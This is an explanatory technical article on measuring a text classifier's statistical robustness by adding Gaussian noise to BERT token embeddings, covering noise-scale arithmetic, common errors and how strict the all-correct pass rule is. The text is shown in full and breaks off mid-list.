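# Measuring a text classifier's statistical robustness with noisy copies of test samples

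## What is measured, and where the measure comes from

The statistical robustness of a text classifier is the percentage of test texts that it still labels correctly when random noise disturbs its input. A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a short fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A classifier can score very well on ordinary text and still change its answer when a word or two changes, so researchers want to measure how much disturbance it tolerates. Shen, Pu and colleagues (2023) developed this measure in *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention*, which came out as a preprint in November 2023 and appeared at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in early 2024.

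"Robustness" covers several things in this field. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists resistance to deliberate attacks and tolerance of noisy inputs as separate parts of robustness. Statistical robustness measures tolerance of noise, although Shen and colleagues chose the amounts of noise with attacks in mind.

### One review, from text to curve

One example from the paper is a short Amazon review titled "Great". The buyer says the product does its job, mentions using it for homemade exercise straps, and adds "love the look of the shiny, all-black". Anyone would label the review positive, and the classifier should too.

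Software first splits the review into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Shen and colleagues count 36 tokens in a tampered version of this review; we assume the original has 30, to keep the arithmetic simple. The model then looks up each token in a table to get its token embedding, a list of *d* numbers. In BERT-large, the study's main classification model (24 layers, 336 million adjustable parameters), *d* is 1,024. The first layer therefore receives the review as 30 lists of 1,024 numbers, and everything after that is arithmetic on those lists.

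A list of numbers also marks a point in space, so we can measure the distance between two embeddings. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. For (1, 2) and (4, 6), this gives √(3² + 4²) = 5. The same calculation works for lists of 1,024 numbers.

Gaussian noise consists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so small shifts are common and large ones rare. The standard deviation of the curve, σ, sets the typical size of a shift and goes by the name of noise scale. To make one noise copy of the review, the tester picks 10% of the tokens at random (3 of the 30) and adds a separate random number to each of the 1,024 coordinates of each chosen embedding. The other 27 embeddings stay as they were. In symbols, if **x**ᵢ is the embedding of token *i* and *S* is the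 set of chosen tokens, the copy contains

**x̃**ᵢ = **x**ᵢ + σ**z**ᵢ for tokens in *S*, and **x̃**ᵢ = **x**ᵢ for all the others,

where **z**ᵢ is a list of *d* independent draws from the bell curve with standard deviation 1. The share of tokens that receive noise, here 10%, is the modification rate.

The perturbation strength, μ (μ_Y in the paper), is the average distance that the 1,024 small shifts together move an embedding. The study sets the noise scale, σ, to 0.03125 times μ. At a strength of 1.5, σ is only about 0.047, so each coordinate barely moves even though the embedding as a whole moves about 1.5. The paper uses "strength" for σ in some places and for μ_Y in others.

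The shifted embeddings in a noise copy will almost never match the embedding of any real token, so the copy exists only as numbers inside the model and can't be typed as text.

The tester repeats the draw until there are 500 copies, choosing new tokens and new noise each time, and runs them all through the classifier. Under the all-correct rule, the review counts as robust at strength 1.5 if the classifier labels all 500 copies "positive", and fails if it labels even one "negative".

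A single review's result is not much use by itself, so the tester does the same with 200 reviews. If 150 of them pass (an invented figure), the classifier's statistical robustness at strength 1.5 is 75%, which gives one point on a graph. Repeating the test at other strengths gives the other points, which together form the classifier's robustness curve. Shen and colleagues draw theirs as bars, with one group for each strength.

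### The problem the measure was made for

The usual score for a classifier is its clean accuracy, the share of undisturbed test texts that it labels correctly. The fine-tuned BERT-large in the study reaches 93% on Amazon reviews. A classifier can score that high and still change its label because of a few odd words.

Word-substitution attacks exploit exactly this. An attack of this kind searches for replacement words that keep a text's meaning for people but change the classifier's answer. TextFooler and PWWS, two of the attack programs in the study, both replace words with synonyms and differ in how they choose them. A third, TextBugger, also alters single letters. The tampered version of the strap review reads "Grande" for "Great", "Ne" for "Does" and "iike" for "love". ("Ne" is not much of a synonym for "Does", and real attacks do not always keep the meaning as well as the definition requires.)

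Shen and colleagues wanted to test dynamic attention, a defence against such attacks. BERT and its relatives are transformers, networks in which a mechanism called attention sets how strongly each token influences the processing of every other token. The researchers had found that in tampered texts, attention tends to shift towards tokens that have little to do with the task. Dynamic attention masks or weakens the influence of the tokens that receive the most attention, and randomly chooses how many of them to target in every layer and on every run.

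This makes the classifier a randomised model, which may give different outputs for the same text. An ordinary BERT classifier is a static model, which always gives the same output for the same input. The study compared the static original with three randomised versions: one with dynamic attention, one with dropout (which switches off a random 10% of the network's internal units) and one with both.

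The natural test of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attacked texts that the attack causes the classifier to get wrong. This rate is harder to interpret when the defence uses randomness, because a randomised model can escape an attack by luck. A tampered text that fails on one run may succeed on the next, and an attacker can send it again. Shen and colleagues themselves raise this objection against dropout. A low attack success rate therefore leaves open whether the randomness has preserved or reduced the classifier's own tolerance. Settling that question requires a measurement that doesn't involve an attacker.

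In principle, the right quantity to measure is the robustness radius, the size of the largest disturbance under which the classifier's answer for a given text provably cannot change. It is the distance in embedding space from the text to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) describes the same boundary as the minimum adversarial distortion, the smallest disturbance that produces a wrong answer. A method that proves a lower limit for this distance gives a certificate that no disturbance below the limit can produce a wrong answer.

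Such a proof has to cover the infinitely many points in the ball. *NLP Verification* (2024), a study of how to carry out these proofs for language, explains that the verification program must therefore reason about the whole region at once. As with statistical robustness, the result for a set of texts is a percentage, here the share of balls for which the proof succeeds. But a successful proof guarantees that the ball contains no counterexample, which testing 500 noisy copies cannot do.

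Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) note in *Towards Robust LLMs* that the work needed for an exact proof grows exponentially with the size of the network. They say one exact method is practical only up to systems like an aircraft collision-avoidance network with around 300 neurons. Faster methods compute approximate bounds instead. According to Shen and colleagues, these bounds become trivial in large models, meaning that the guaranteed radius is too small to be useful. They also reject training methods that make a model easier to certify, citing long running times, worse performance on the original task and poor transfer from one type of attack to another in their conference slides.

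A probabilistic approach also exists, though Shen and colleagues dismiss it as "infeasible for large language models". It requires a smoothed classifier, which runs the original classifier on many randomly altered versions of a text and combines the answers. For example, *CluCERT* (2025) hides randomly chosen words, fills the gaps and combines the classifier's answers to the resulting texts.

"Infeasible" is too strong for a model the size of BERT-large. A table in *NLP Verification* lists several certificates of this type for transformers with around 100 million parameters, the earliest from 2020, and one from 2023 for a transformer with around a billion. The better objection is that the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original model or a particular randomised version of it.

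The radius is hard to define for a randomised model because every run is in effect a slightly different classifier with its own safe region around the text. A disturbance is harmless on all runs only if it lies where all those regions overlap. Shen and colleagues give two reasons for turning to random sampling: the difficulty of "capturing the robustness space of a dynamic model" and the difficulty of certifying a deep transformer at all.

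So they relaxed the requirement. They fixed a noise strength, sampled noise at that strength, and counted the texts whose answers stayed the same, instead of looking for the distance at which each text's answer first changes. For the general idea they cite Webb and colleagues, who had proposed measuring the probability that a random input is a counterexample instead of checking whether any counterexample exists.

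### The original settings

The robustness test in Shen and colleagues used only the Amazon data, although other parts of the paper also cover toxic tweets and spam.

| Setting | Value in the original study |
|---|---|
| Texts | 200 Amazon product reviews |
| Labels | positive, negative |
| Noise copies per text at each strength | 500 |
| Perturbation strengths (μ) | 14, from 0.9 to 2.2 |
| Modification rates | 10%, 20% and 40% |
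| Condition for a robust text | all 500 copies classified correctly |

The range of strengths, 0.9 to 2.2, is based on real attacks. It is roughly the distance between a word's embedding and that of the synonym that TextFooler or PWWS substitutes for it. Fourteen evenly spaced values cover this range in steps of 0.1. The main modification rate, 10%, is also meant to match practical attacks, while the two higher rates show the effect of adding noise to more of the text. In the 30-token review, the main rate disturbs 3 tokens and the higher rates disturb 6 and 12.

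With these settings, one classifier has to process 200 × 500 × 14 = 1.4 million noise copies at each modification rate. This is probably why the test uses 200 reviews, while the attack experiments in the same paper use 1,000 texts each.

Shen and colleagues do not state which of their three methods of adapting BERT-large to the review task produced the classifier in the robustness test. They either retrain all the model's parameters (fine-tuning), or freeze them and train a small set of extra vectors, placed at the input (prompt-tuning) or at every layer (prefix-tuning). Anyone who wants to repeat the test has to guess, and fine-tuning is the most likely choice because it comes first in most of the paper's other experiments.

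### Later use of the procedure

Searches of arXiv and the open web up to October 2026 found no later study that repeats the exact procedure. They did not include a citation index, so they may have missed such a study. They did find work that shares some elements of the procedure.

*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to text embeddings in models that handle images and text together, and averages the results over 100 draws of noise. *Label Forensics* (2025) adds noise to the embedding of a whole sentence, turns the result back into text and has a classifier label it. It then searches for the largest noise scale at which a set share of the noisy versions, such as 70%, keep the original label. Neither paper uses the all-correct rule, and *Label Forensics* also differs from the procedure of Shen and colleagues in giving the classifier actual text.

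The most similar study is by Levy and colleagues, who do not cite Shen and colleagues. They also make random variants of each test sentence, up to 1,000 per sentence, and feed them to a BERT classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative. But their variants contain real words, because the program replaces words at random positions with words that have similar embeddings. They also score differently, reporting the share of variants that the classifier still gets right. A sentence with 499 right answers out of 500 would score 99.8%, but it would fail under the all-correct rule.

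## Choosing the perturbation strengths and the noise scale

Before making noisy copies, a tester has to choose the perturbation strengths, μ, and calculate the noise scale, σ, that produces each one. The strengths determine which disturbances the test covers. Calculating σ takes only arithmetic, but an error is easy to miss because the software still runs and draws a plausible curve.

### Where 0.9 to 2.2 comes from

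Shen and colleagues matched their range to the word swaps that TextFooler and PWWS make. They measured the size of each swap as the distance ‖**x** − **x′**‖ between the old word's embedding, **x**, and the new word's embedding, **x′**. For example, if an attack turns "Great" into "Grande", the size is the distance between the embeddings of those two words.

Appendix D of the paper shows these distances in a histogram that stacks the swap counts from the two attacks. The researchers write that the distance "typically falls within the range of 0.9 to 2.2", and they test that interval.

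This is a sensible way to pick a range. Noise far below 0.9 would be milder than almost anything the two attacks do, and noise far above 2.2 would be harsher. (Equal length does not make noise equivalent to a swap. As *d_X-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) works out, a noisy embedding stays closer to its own word than to another unless the noise reaches more than halfway towards that other word.)

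However, the appendix doesn't define "typically", so the interval could contain 80% or 99% of the swaps. It also omits the number of pairs and the treatment of words that the model splits into several tokens. Because the bars are stacked, the attack that replaced more words has more influence on the overall shape.

The histogram does not include TextBugger. Shen and colleagues say only that they chose synonym attacks as representatives. Excluding TextBugger also makes practical sense because its misspelt words tend to break into fragments. BERT-large, for example, splits "iike" into "ii" and a remainder, which leaves no single embedding to compare with that of "love".

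### Measuring a range for another model

Anyone testing a different classifier can repeat the measurement and fill in the missing details along the way:

1. Run two or more word-substitution attacks on the trained classifier, using texts that will not appear in the robustness test. Save each original word with its replacement.
2. Read off both embeddings at the point in the model where the noise will go in, and compute the Euclidean distance between them.
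3. Choose two percentiles of these distances as the ends of the range, and publish them with the results. The 5th and 95th are a reasonable choice.
4. Space the strengths evenly between the two ends.

Percentiles are safer than the smallest and largest distances, since a single odd swap could determine either one. Estimating percentiles well requires a decent number of pairs. With 1,000 independent pairs, the estimated 5th percentile will usually lie between the true 3.6th and 6.4th, which is good enough here. With 100 pairs, it could easily land at the true 1st or 9th. Pairs from the same text are not quite independent, so it's better to collect them from many texts than to take dozens from a few long ones.

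The tester needs a rule for words that the tokenizer splits into several pieces. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021), a study of how BERT represents common and rare words, uses the embedding of a word's first piece. This is simple, but it gives two different words that begin with the same piece a distance of zero. The alternative is to keep only pairs in which both words are single tokens. Shen and colleagues did something similar in a separate experiment on attention, where they kept only the tampered texts whose tokens matched the original's one to one. Keeping only single-token pairs removes mostly rare words, which tend to lie further from their neighbours, so the range may come out a little low. A tester who drops pairs should report how many.

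The right distance to use between two words depends on where the noise goes in. Before its first layer, BERT adds two vectors to a token's table entry, one for the token's position and one for the input segment it belongs to. It then normalises the sum, which shifts and rescales the numbers to a standard size. If the noise goes in before the normalisation, the tester can use the distance between the two table entries, because both words sit at the same position and the added vectors cancel. If the noise goes in after the normalisation, the tester has to measure the distance there too.

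For *m* evenly spaced strengths between *a* and *b*, the step is (*b* − *a*)/(*m* − 1), which is 0.1 in the original study. With that study's numbers of texts and copies, each extra strength adds 100,000 classifications. A strength of 0 is still worth adding because it makes every copy identical to the original text. A static model should then score exactly its clean accuracy on those texts, and any other result points to a bug.

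### Why a range does not carry over

The range 0.9 to 2.2 will not suit every model, because embedding distances have no fixed unit. Suppose someone multiplied every number in BERT's input tables by ten. The normalisation step would remove the factor, and the classifier would give practically the same answers, but every synonym would lie ten times as far from its original. A perturbation of strength 1.5, applied before the normalisation, would therefore disturb the original model seriously and the rescaled one only slightly.

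Even within one model, the distances vary from word to word. In *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) grouped BERT's word embeddings by how often each word occurs in Wikipedia. For each group, they measured the embeddings' average length and average distance to their nearest neighbours in the table.

| Frequency rank of the word | Average length of its embedding | Average distance to its 3 nearest neighbours |
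|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 100 to 500 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| 500 to 5,000 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 5,000 and beyond | 1.45 | 1.30 |

At a strength of 0.9, the noise moves one of the 100 most common words further than the average distance to its closest neighbours. It moves a word outside the top 500 much less than that distance. A single strength therefore disturbs common words more than rare ones, relative to how close their neighbours are. *Learning to Perturb Word Embeddings for Out-of-distribution QA* (2021), which trains a noise generator to make question-answering systems more reliable, found the same pattern in BERT. Its generator learned to move rare words further than frequent ones. Shen and colleagues use one strength for every token, which keeps the test simple but hides this difference.

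The figures from Li and colleagues also make the top of the original range look high. Two embeddings of length 1.45 at right angles to each other are √(1.45² + 1.45²) ≈ 2.05 apart. To be 2.2 apart, they would need an angle of more than 90° between them, which is odd for two words that are meant to be synonyms. *Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT* (2021), using a 768-dimensional BERT, likewise found average distances between a token and its neighbours below 2.

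This could be because the table in BERT-large holds longer vectors, because the attacks favour very rare words, or because Shen and colleagues measured the distances at a later point in the model. They don't say where they measured them. Any of these would be a reason to measure the distances again before using 0.9 to 2.2 elsewhere.

Training can also affect these distances, because fine-tuning changes the embedding table. Prompt-tuning and prefix-tuning leave it unchanged. The changes from fine-tuning are probably small in most cases, but it takes no extra work to measure the distances on the finished classifier instead of the model it started from. The four versions that Shen and colleagues compare differ in the randomness they add during a run, so the same range of perturbation strengths can be used for all four.

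Moving the noise to another layer changes the distances far more. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that normalisation, before a learned rescaling, makes the squares of a token's *d* numbers add up to *d*. In BERT-large, *d* is 1,024, so every token has a length of √1,024 = 32. Noise of length 1.5 is longer than a typical embedding in the table from Li and colleagues, but it's less than 5% of a normalised token's length. The learned rescaling then changes the lengths by an amount that differs between models.

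Some researchers avoid the problem by setting the noise relative to something inside the model. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) perturbs the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Each perturbation is 0.2 times as long as the distance between that token's vector and the next token's, which keeps the effects comparable across tokens and layers. *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026) adds noise to learned vectors from which a model reconstructs a whole text, and sets the noise's length to between 5% and 100% of the vector's own length. Relative settings like these are easier to apply across different models, but a reader can't tell from "20% of the embedding's length" how the noise compares with an attack that swaps a word.

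Zhang and colleagues keep that connection but work at a very different scale. They prove that certain attention patterns in a transformer hold for every disturbance up to a given size, and they check that size against the distance to the nearest other token. Their limits of 0.001 and 0.002 come to between 3% and 7% of that distance. The test by Shen and colleagues starts at about the size of a full word swap, where proofs of this kind are out of reach. (The raw numbers are not comparable, because Zhang and colleagues measure the largest change in any one coordinate and not the Euclidean distance.)

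### A range based on the distance between classes

The range can also come from the data alone, with no attack involved. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, look for the two closest data points that carry different labels, and take half the distance between them:

ε_min = ½ · min ‖**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ‖, taken over all pairs with different labels.

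Regions of this radius around data points with different labels never overlap, so a good enough classifier could label every noisy point correctly. Any accuracy that a real classifier loses is therefore avoidable in principle. The range of 0.9 to 2.2 doesn't guarantee this separation, so even the best possible classifier might mislabel some noisy points at 2.2.

A loss of accuracy that is avoidable in principle can still be very hard to avoid in practice. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the closest pair with different labels is 0.212 apart, measured by the largest difference in any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The noise limit is half that distance, 0.106, or 27 of the 255 steps of colour. Random noise up to this limit reduced a normally trained network's accuracy from 91.7% to 59.3%. Siedel and colleagues reduced the loss to about zero by training on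 noisy images, but accuracy on clean images then dropped by three percentage points. On a simple dataset with two coordinates per point, the limit was only 0.004, and an ordinary classifier lost about a tenth of a percentage point.

They acknowledge that their limit is weak, since nothing special happens to the accuracy at ε_min and other noise levels rank the classifiers just as well. They also advise testers to use the disturbances an application will face when those are known. Word-substitution attacks are a known disturbance, so this advice supports Shen and colleagues' choice.

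Siedel and colleagues did not test text, and the rule would be awkward to apply to it. Reviews vary in length, so we would first have to define the distance between two of them. Two reviews with opposite labels may also differ by a single word, as "I love it" and "I hate it" do. If those two words were 1.5 apart (an invented figure), ε_min could be at most 0.75, which is below the entire original range. If the data contained two identical short reviews with different labels, ε_min would be zero.

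Their noise is uniform, so every value up to the limit is equally likely and none exceeds it. They chose it so that they could compare the noise directly with the separation distance. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, but it can still produce a disturbance of roughly a chosen size, because a word embedding has so many coordinates that the length of the noise vector hardly varies.

### From strength to noise scale

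The noise on one embedding consists of *d* separate numbers, σz₁ to σz_d, where each z is a draw from the standard bell curve. Its length is

L = √((σz₁)² + … + (σz_d)²) = σ√Q, where Q = z₁² + … + z_d².

Each squared draw has an average of 1 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 2. The variances of independent numbers add up, so Q has an average of *d* and a variance of 2*d*. For *d* = 1,024, Q is about 1,024, with a standard deviation of √2,048 ≈ 45.

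When Q is near *d*, a small change in it changes √Q by about that amount divided by 2√d, so the standard deviation of √Q is close to √(2d)/(2√d) = 1/√2, or about 0.71. For 1,024 dimensions, √Q is about 32, give or take 0.71.

√Q follows the chi distribution with *d* degrees of freedom, where *d* is the number of independent draws. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) proves that the mean of this distribution lies between d/√(d + 1) and √d. For 1,024 dimensions, the mean is therefore between 31.98 and 32, close enough to √d that the difference doesn't matter for this test.

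Multiplying by σ gives the length of the noise:

average of L ≈ σ√d, standard deviation of L ≈ σ/√2.

The tester wants the average to equal μ, so

**σ = μ/√d.**

The spread of √Q stays near 0.71 however many dimensions there are, while √d keeps growing. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) describes this geometrically, with a vector of standard Gaussian draws staying within a bounded distance of a sphere of radius √d. The spread is about 1/√(2d) of the average length, so the lengths vary by around half their average in two dimensions but by only 2.2% in 1,024.

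Shen and colleagues explain their factor of 0.03125 only by saying that the distance follows a "χ-like distribution". The number is exactly 1/32, or 1/√1,024, and BERT-large has 1,024 dimensions. The paper does not spell this out, but the arithmetic leaves little doubt that the factor is 1/√d for this particular model. ("Like" is fair, because it is the distance divided by σ that follows the chi distribution.)

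At μ = 1.5, σ is about 0.047 and the noise vectors have lengths of 1.50 ± 0.03, so about two thirds of the noisy embeddings move a distance of between 1.47 and 1.53. An embedding of length 1.45 with 1,024 coordinates has a typical coordinate of 1.45/32 ≈ 0.045. If the embeddings in BERT-large have roughly that length, the noise added to each coordinate is typically about as large as the coordinate itself.

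The spread also limits how finely it's worth spacing the strengths. It grows with μ, from 0.02 at a strength of 0.9 to 0.05 at 2.2. With steps of 0.1, the lengths at neighbouring strengths barely overlap at the bottom of the range. At the top, a draw at 2.1 is longer than a draw at 2.2 about 7% of the time, so steps much smaller than 0.1 would mostly repeat the same test in that part of the range.

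The factor has to change with the model's embedding size. The next table shows the correct factor for four sizes, and the noise that results if the tester uses 0.03125 for all of them.

| Dimensions (*d*) | Correct factor (1/√d) | Actual length at μ = 1.5 with 0.03125 | What 0.9 to 2.2 turns into |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.0884 | 0.53 | 0.32 to 0.78 |
| 768 | 0.0361 | 1.30 | 0.78 to 1.91 |
| 1,024 | 0.03125 | 1.50 | 0.90 to 2.20 |
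| 4,096 | 0.0156 | 3.00 | 1.80 to 4.40 |

The error most likely to mislead is in the row for 768 dimensions, the size of the smaller standard BERT. The noise there is 13% too short, which is enough to make a model look more robust than it is, yet the error is hard to see on a graph. With 4,096 dimensions, the noise is twice as long as intended, and most of the test lies beyond the range the tester chose.

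The tester can also do without σ by drawing a Gaussian vector **z** and rescaling it to μ**z**/‖**z**‖, which has a length of exactly μ. *Proto-Tokens* rescales its noise in this way. Rescaling does not favour any direction, because the length and direction of a standard Gaussian vector are independent, as *Fluctuations of nodal sets on the 3-torus and general cancellation phenomena* (2020) restates. In 1,024 dimensions it removes a spread in length of only 2.2%, so the results should barely change. Rescaling is probably the better choice for a new study because there is no factor to get wrong, but a repeat of the original test should keep the Gaussian lengths.

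### Errors of scale, and how to catch them

Appendix D of the paper gives 0.9 to 2.2 as the range of σ, but Section VII gives it as the range of μ_Y. Section VII must be right, because the histogram shows distances between whole embeddings, whereas σ is the size of the shift in a single coordinate.

Following the appendix literally would mean adding noise with σ = 0.9 to each of 1,024 coordinates. That noise would have a length of 0.9 × 32 ≈ 29, or about 70 at σ = 2.2. Even 29 is some 20 times the average length of the rare-word embeddings that Li and colleagues measured. The noise would overwhelm the original words, and the curve would show how well the classifier performs when a few tokens are pure noise. The phrase "standard Gaussian noise" in Section VII could also mislead, because it normally means a standard deviation of 1, which would give a length of 32 at every strength.

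Two further mistakes can occur in the code. First, some software takes the variance of a normal distribution instead of its standard deviation. If a tester enters 0.047 there, the standard deviation becomes √0.047 ≈ 0.22, and the noise has a length of about 6.9 instead of the intended 1.5. Second, a tester might draw one random number per token and add it to all 1,024 coordinates. The average length is then about 1.2, which could be mistaken for 1.5 in a quick check, but the individual lengths vary by around 0.9 instead of 0.03. All the noise also lies along a single line in the embedding space, so the test covers almost none of the directions it should.

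Noise settings from other papers need converting before they can be compared with μ. *NEFTune* (2023) adds noise to embeddings during training to improve a model's answers. Its final noise coefficient depends on the length of the text and a base setting, α, so an α of 5 has no fixed equivalent in μ. *Privacy-Preserving BERT* adds noise to embeddings to hide the words a user typed. Its noise follows a different distribution and has an average length of *n*/η, where *n* is the number of dimensions and η is the privacy setting. The mildest setting, η = 175, gives an average length of 768/175 ≈ 4.4, about twice the top of the range in Shen and colleagues.

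That study also compared the distances its noise produced with the formula, and they agreed. Every robustness test should start with the same check. The tester takes one text, makes the noisy copies at one strength and subtracts the original embeddings from the noisy ones. Tokens that received no noise should show a difference of exactly zero. For the other tokens, the tester computes the average and standard deviation of the differences' lengths. The average should be μ and the standard deviation μ/√(2d), which for BERT-large at a strength of 1.5 are 1.50 and 0.033.

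It is best to measure the lengths right where the noise is added, before normalisation or dropout can change them. Three noisy tokens in each of 500 copies give 1,500 lengths, and their mean should be within about 0.002 of the target. A mean of 1.49 already means something is wrong in the code.

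## Testing the copies and computing the percentage

Once the noise has the right length, the tester runs the rest of the test as a loop. This requires the trained classifier, *N* labelled texts not used in its training, a modification rate, a list of strengths and a number of copies, *n*. In the original study, *N* was 200 and *n* was 500.

1. Take a text and its correct label. Multiply the number of its tokens by the modification rate to get *k*, the number of tokens to disturb in each copy.
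2. Take a strength, μ, and set the noise scale to σ = μ/√d.
3. Pick *k* different tokens at random and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of their embeddings.
4. Classify this copy. If the label is wrong, record a fail for the text at this strength, note how many copies it took, and go to step 6.
5. If the label is right, return to step 3 for the next copy. After *n* correct copies, record a pass.
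6. Go back to step 2 for the next strength. When the strengths run out, go back to step 1 for the next text.
7. For each strength, compute the percentage of the *N* texts that passed.

Stopping at the first error can't change the result, because one wrong copy is enough to fail the text. Shen and colleagues don't mention this shortcut, so they may have run all 500 copies every time.

A static model must be in evaluation mode before the loop starts. This turns off dropout, which many models use during training and which would otherwise randomise the outputs. The tester can check the mode by running one text twice. The output scores should match apart from tiny rounding differences.

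### Details that change the result

Several steps in this list have more than one reasonable reading, and some of the readings give very different percentages.

The first ambiguity is whether each copy gets a new set of tokens. After describing how to pick tokens and add noise, Shen and colleagues write that "this process is repeated 500 times", which most naturally means new tokens for every copy. Suppose a 30-token review depends on one word, and noise on that word flips the classifier's answer 10% of the time, while noise elsewhere never does. With three new tokens per copy, a tenth of the copies have noise on that word, and 1% of all copies fail. The review then has less than a 1% chance of passing all 500 copies. If the tester instead picks three tokens once and changes only the noise, there is a 90% chance that the word isn't among them, in which case the review passes.

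Some tokens aren't words. BERT puts a marker at the start and end of every text, and a BERT classifier normally computes its answer from the start marker's final vector. If both markers are eligible for noise, a 30-token review has 32 candidates, and about 47 of the 500 copies will disturb the start marker, which no word-substitution attack can do. When Shen and colleagues choose tokens for their defence, they skip these markers and the extra vectors that prompt-tuning and prefix-tuning add. They don't say whether the noise test also skips them. It probably should, since the noise strengths come from word swaps.

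Padding needs the same care because software often fills short texts up to a common length with blank tokens that the model ignores. If it pads our review to 128 positions and the tester draws 12 of them at random, only 2.8 real tokens get noise on average, and about 3% of the copies have no noisy real tokens.

Rounding matters for short texts. Ten percent of 36 tokens is 3.6, and the defence in Shen and colleagues rounds such numbers down. If the noise test does the same, a nine-token text receives no noise at the 10% rate, so it counts as robust at every noise strength if the classifier labels the original correctly. A 19-token text gets noise on only one token, a rate of about 5%. Rounding to the nearest whole number, with a minimum of one, avoids the worst of these errors.

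Where the noise is added probably makes the largest difference. Noise of length 1.5 is about as long as a rare word's embedding before BERT's normalisation step, but only about a twentieth as long as a token's vector after it (ignoring the learned rescaling). Two testers could therefore both report a strength of 1.5 after running very different tests.

Shen and colleagues say only that they add noise to "the embeddings of the selected tokens". The simplest way to do this in common BERT software is to give the model ready-made embeddings instead of token numbers. The software then adds the position vectors and normalises the result, so the noise is added before normalisation. They probably did it this way, but that's a guess, and anyone publishing a curve should say where they added the noise.

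### Texts that the classifier already gets wrong

The original description does not specify whether the 200 reviews include any that the classifier mislabels without noise. If they do, clean accuracy limits how high the curve can go. At 93% accuracy, the classifier mislabels about 14 of the 200 reviews before any noise is added, and each of these could pass only if the noise corrected the label in all 500 copies.

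Leaving these texts in measures the share of all texts that the classifier labels correctly both with and without noise. Taking them out isolates the effect of the noise. If 150 reviews pass, the result is 75% of all 200 but 81% of the 186 that the classifier labels correctly without noise. Either figure is fine as long as the reader knows which one it is, and a tester can easily give both.

Whether to include texts that a model mislabels without noise matters more when models differ in clean accuracy. In Shen and colleagues, clean accuracy ranges from 92.27% to 93.20% among the four fine-tuned versions, a gap of about two reviews in 200, and from 87.60% to 91.60% among the prompt-tuned versions, a gap of eight. If the mislabelled texts are included, part of any difference between the prompt-tuned versions' curves would not come from noise. But if each model's own mistakes are dropped, the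 models are tested on different texts. The fairest option is to keep only the texts that every model labels correctly without noise.

A tester could also compare each copy's label with the label the classifier gave the original text, instead of with the correct label. Levy and colleagues define robustness at a single input this way. Under their definition, a review that the classifier confidently mislabels counts as robust if its noisy copies get the same wrong label. That makes sense for measuring stability, but the all-correct rule requires the labels to be correct.

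### How much noise the whole text receives

The strength μ describes the noise on one token, and the modification rate sets how many tokens get it. To find the total, we can join all the token embeddings of a text into one long list and measure the length of the noise in that list. Squared lengths add up, so with *k* noisy tokens

total length = √(L₁² + … + L_k²) ≈ √(kμ²) = μ√k.

In a 40-token text at a strength of 1.5, the 10% rate disturbs four tokens and gives a total of 1.5 × √4 = 3.0. The 40% rate disturbs 16 tokens, four times as many, but only doubles the total to 1.5 × √16 = 6.0.

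| Tokens in the text | Total noise at 10% | Total noise at 20% | Total noise at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 40 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 160 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 12.0 |

*(Strength μ = 1.5 throughout.)*

A long review at a low rate can therefore receive as much total noise as a short one at a high rate. The two aren't equally hard to classify, because the 160-token review at 10% still has 144 clean tokens, while the 40-token review at 40% has only 24. But the total is the right number to use when comparing with a method that limits the disturbance to the whole input, so the lengths of the test texts should be reported.

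A tester could also reach a total of 6.0 in the 40-token text by keeping the 10% rate and raising the strength to 3.0. That would move four tokens well beyond the distance of a typical synonym. Raising the rate instead increases the damage to the text while keeping each token within the range of real word swaps.

The rate also determines which combinations of words the test covers. With three noisy tokens out of 30, each token gets noise in about 50 of the 500 copies, and each pair of tokens gets noise together in three or four. The 500 copies leave most of the 4,060 possible sets of three untried. The attack on the strap review changed exactly three words, and the chance that at least one copy disturbs all three is about 12%. At the 40% rate, each copy disturbs 12 tokens, so about 27 copies will disturb all three words, along with nine others.

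### How strict the all-correct rule is

Let *p* be the failure probability, the chance that one random noise copy of a text comes out wrong at a given strength. The copies are independent, so the chance that all *n* are right is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Even a very small *p* adds up over 500 tries:

| Failure probability (*p*) | Chance of passing with 100 copies | With 500 copies | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
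| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.14% | 87% | 50% | 25% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% |

With 500 copies, a text will almost certainly fail if the classifier has a 1% chance of misclassifying each copy, and will usually pass if that chance is 1 in 10,000. Over a wide range between these values, the result depends heavily on luck. When the chance, *p*, is 0.14%, the text is about equally likely to pass or fail, and a second run with fresh noise could easily reverse the result.

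*Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) defines a network as probabilistically robust if it is robust with a probability of at least 1 − ε over the inputs it is likely to receive, where the user chooses ε. The all-correct rule has no ε, and the number of copies, *n*, sets only an approximate threshold. As a text's failure probability *p* rises from 0.01% to 0.6%, its chance of passing with 500 copies drops from 95% to 5%. The chance of passing is 50% when *p* is roughly 0.69/*n*, so doubling the number of copies halves that value of *p*.

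This means that results with different numbers of copies aren't comparable. Imagine a classifier for which 60% of the texts never fail, 20% have a failure probability of 0.1%, and 20% have one of 1%. Its expected statistical robustness is

- 85% with 100 copies
- 72% with 500 copies
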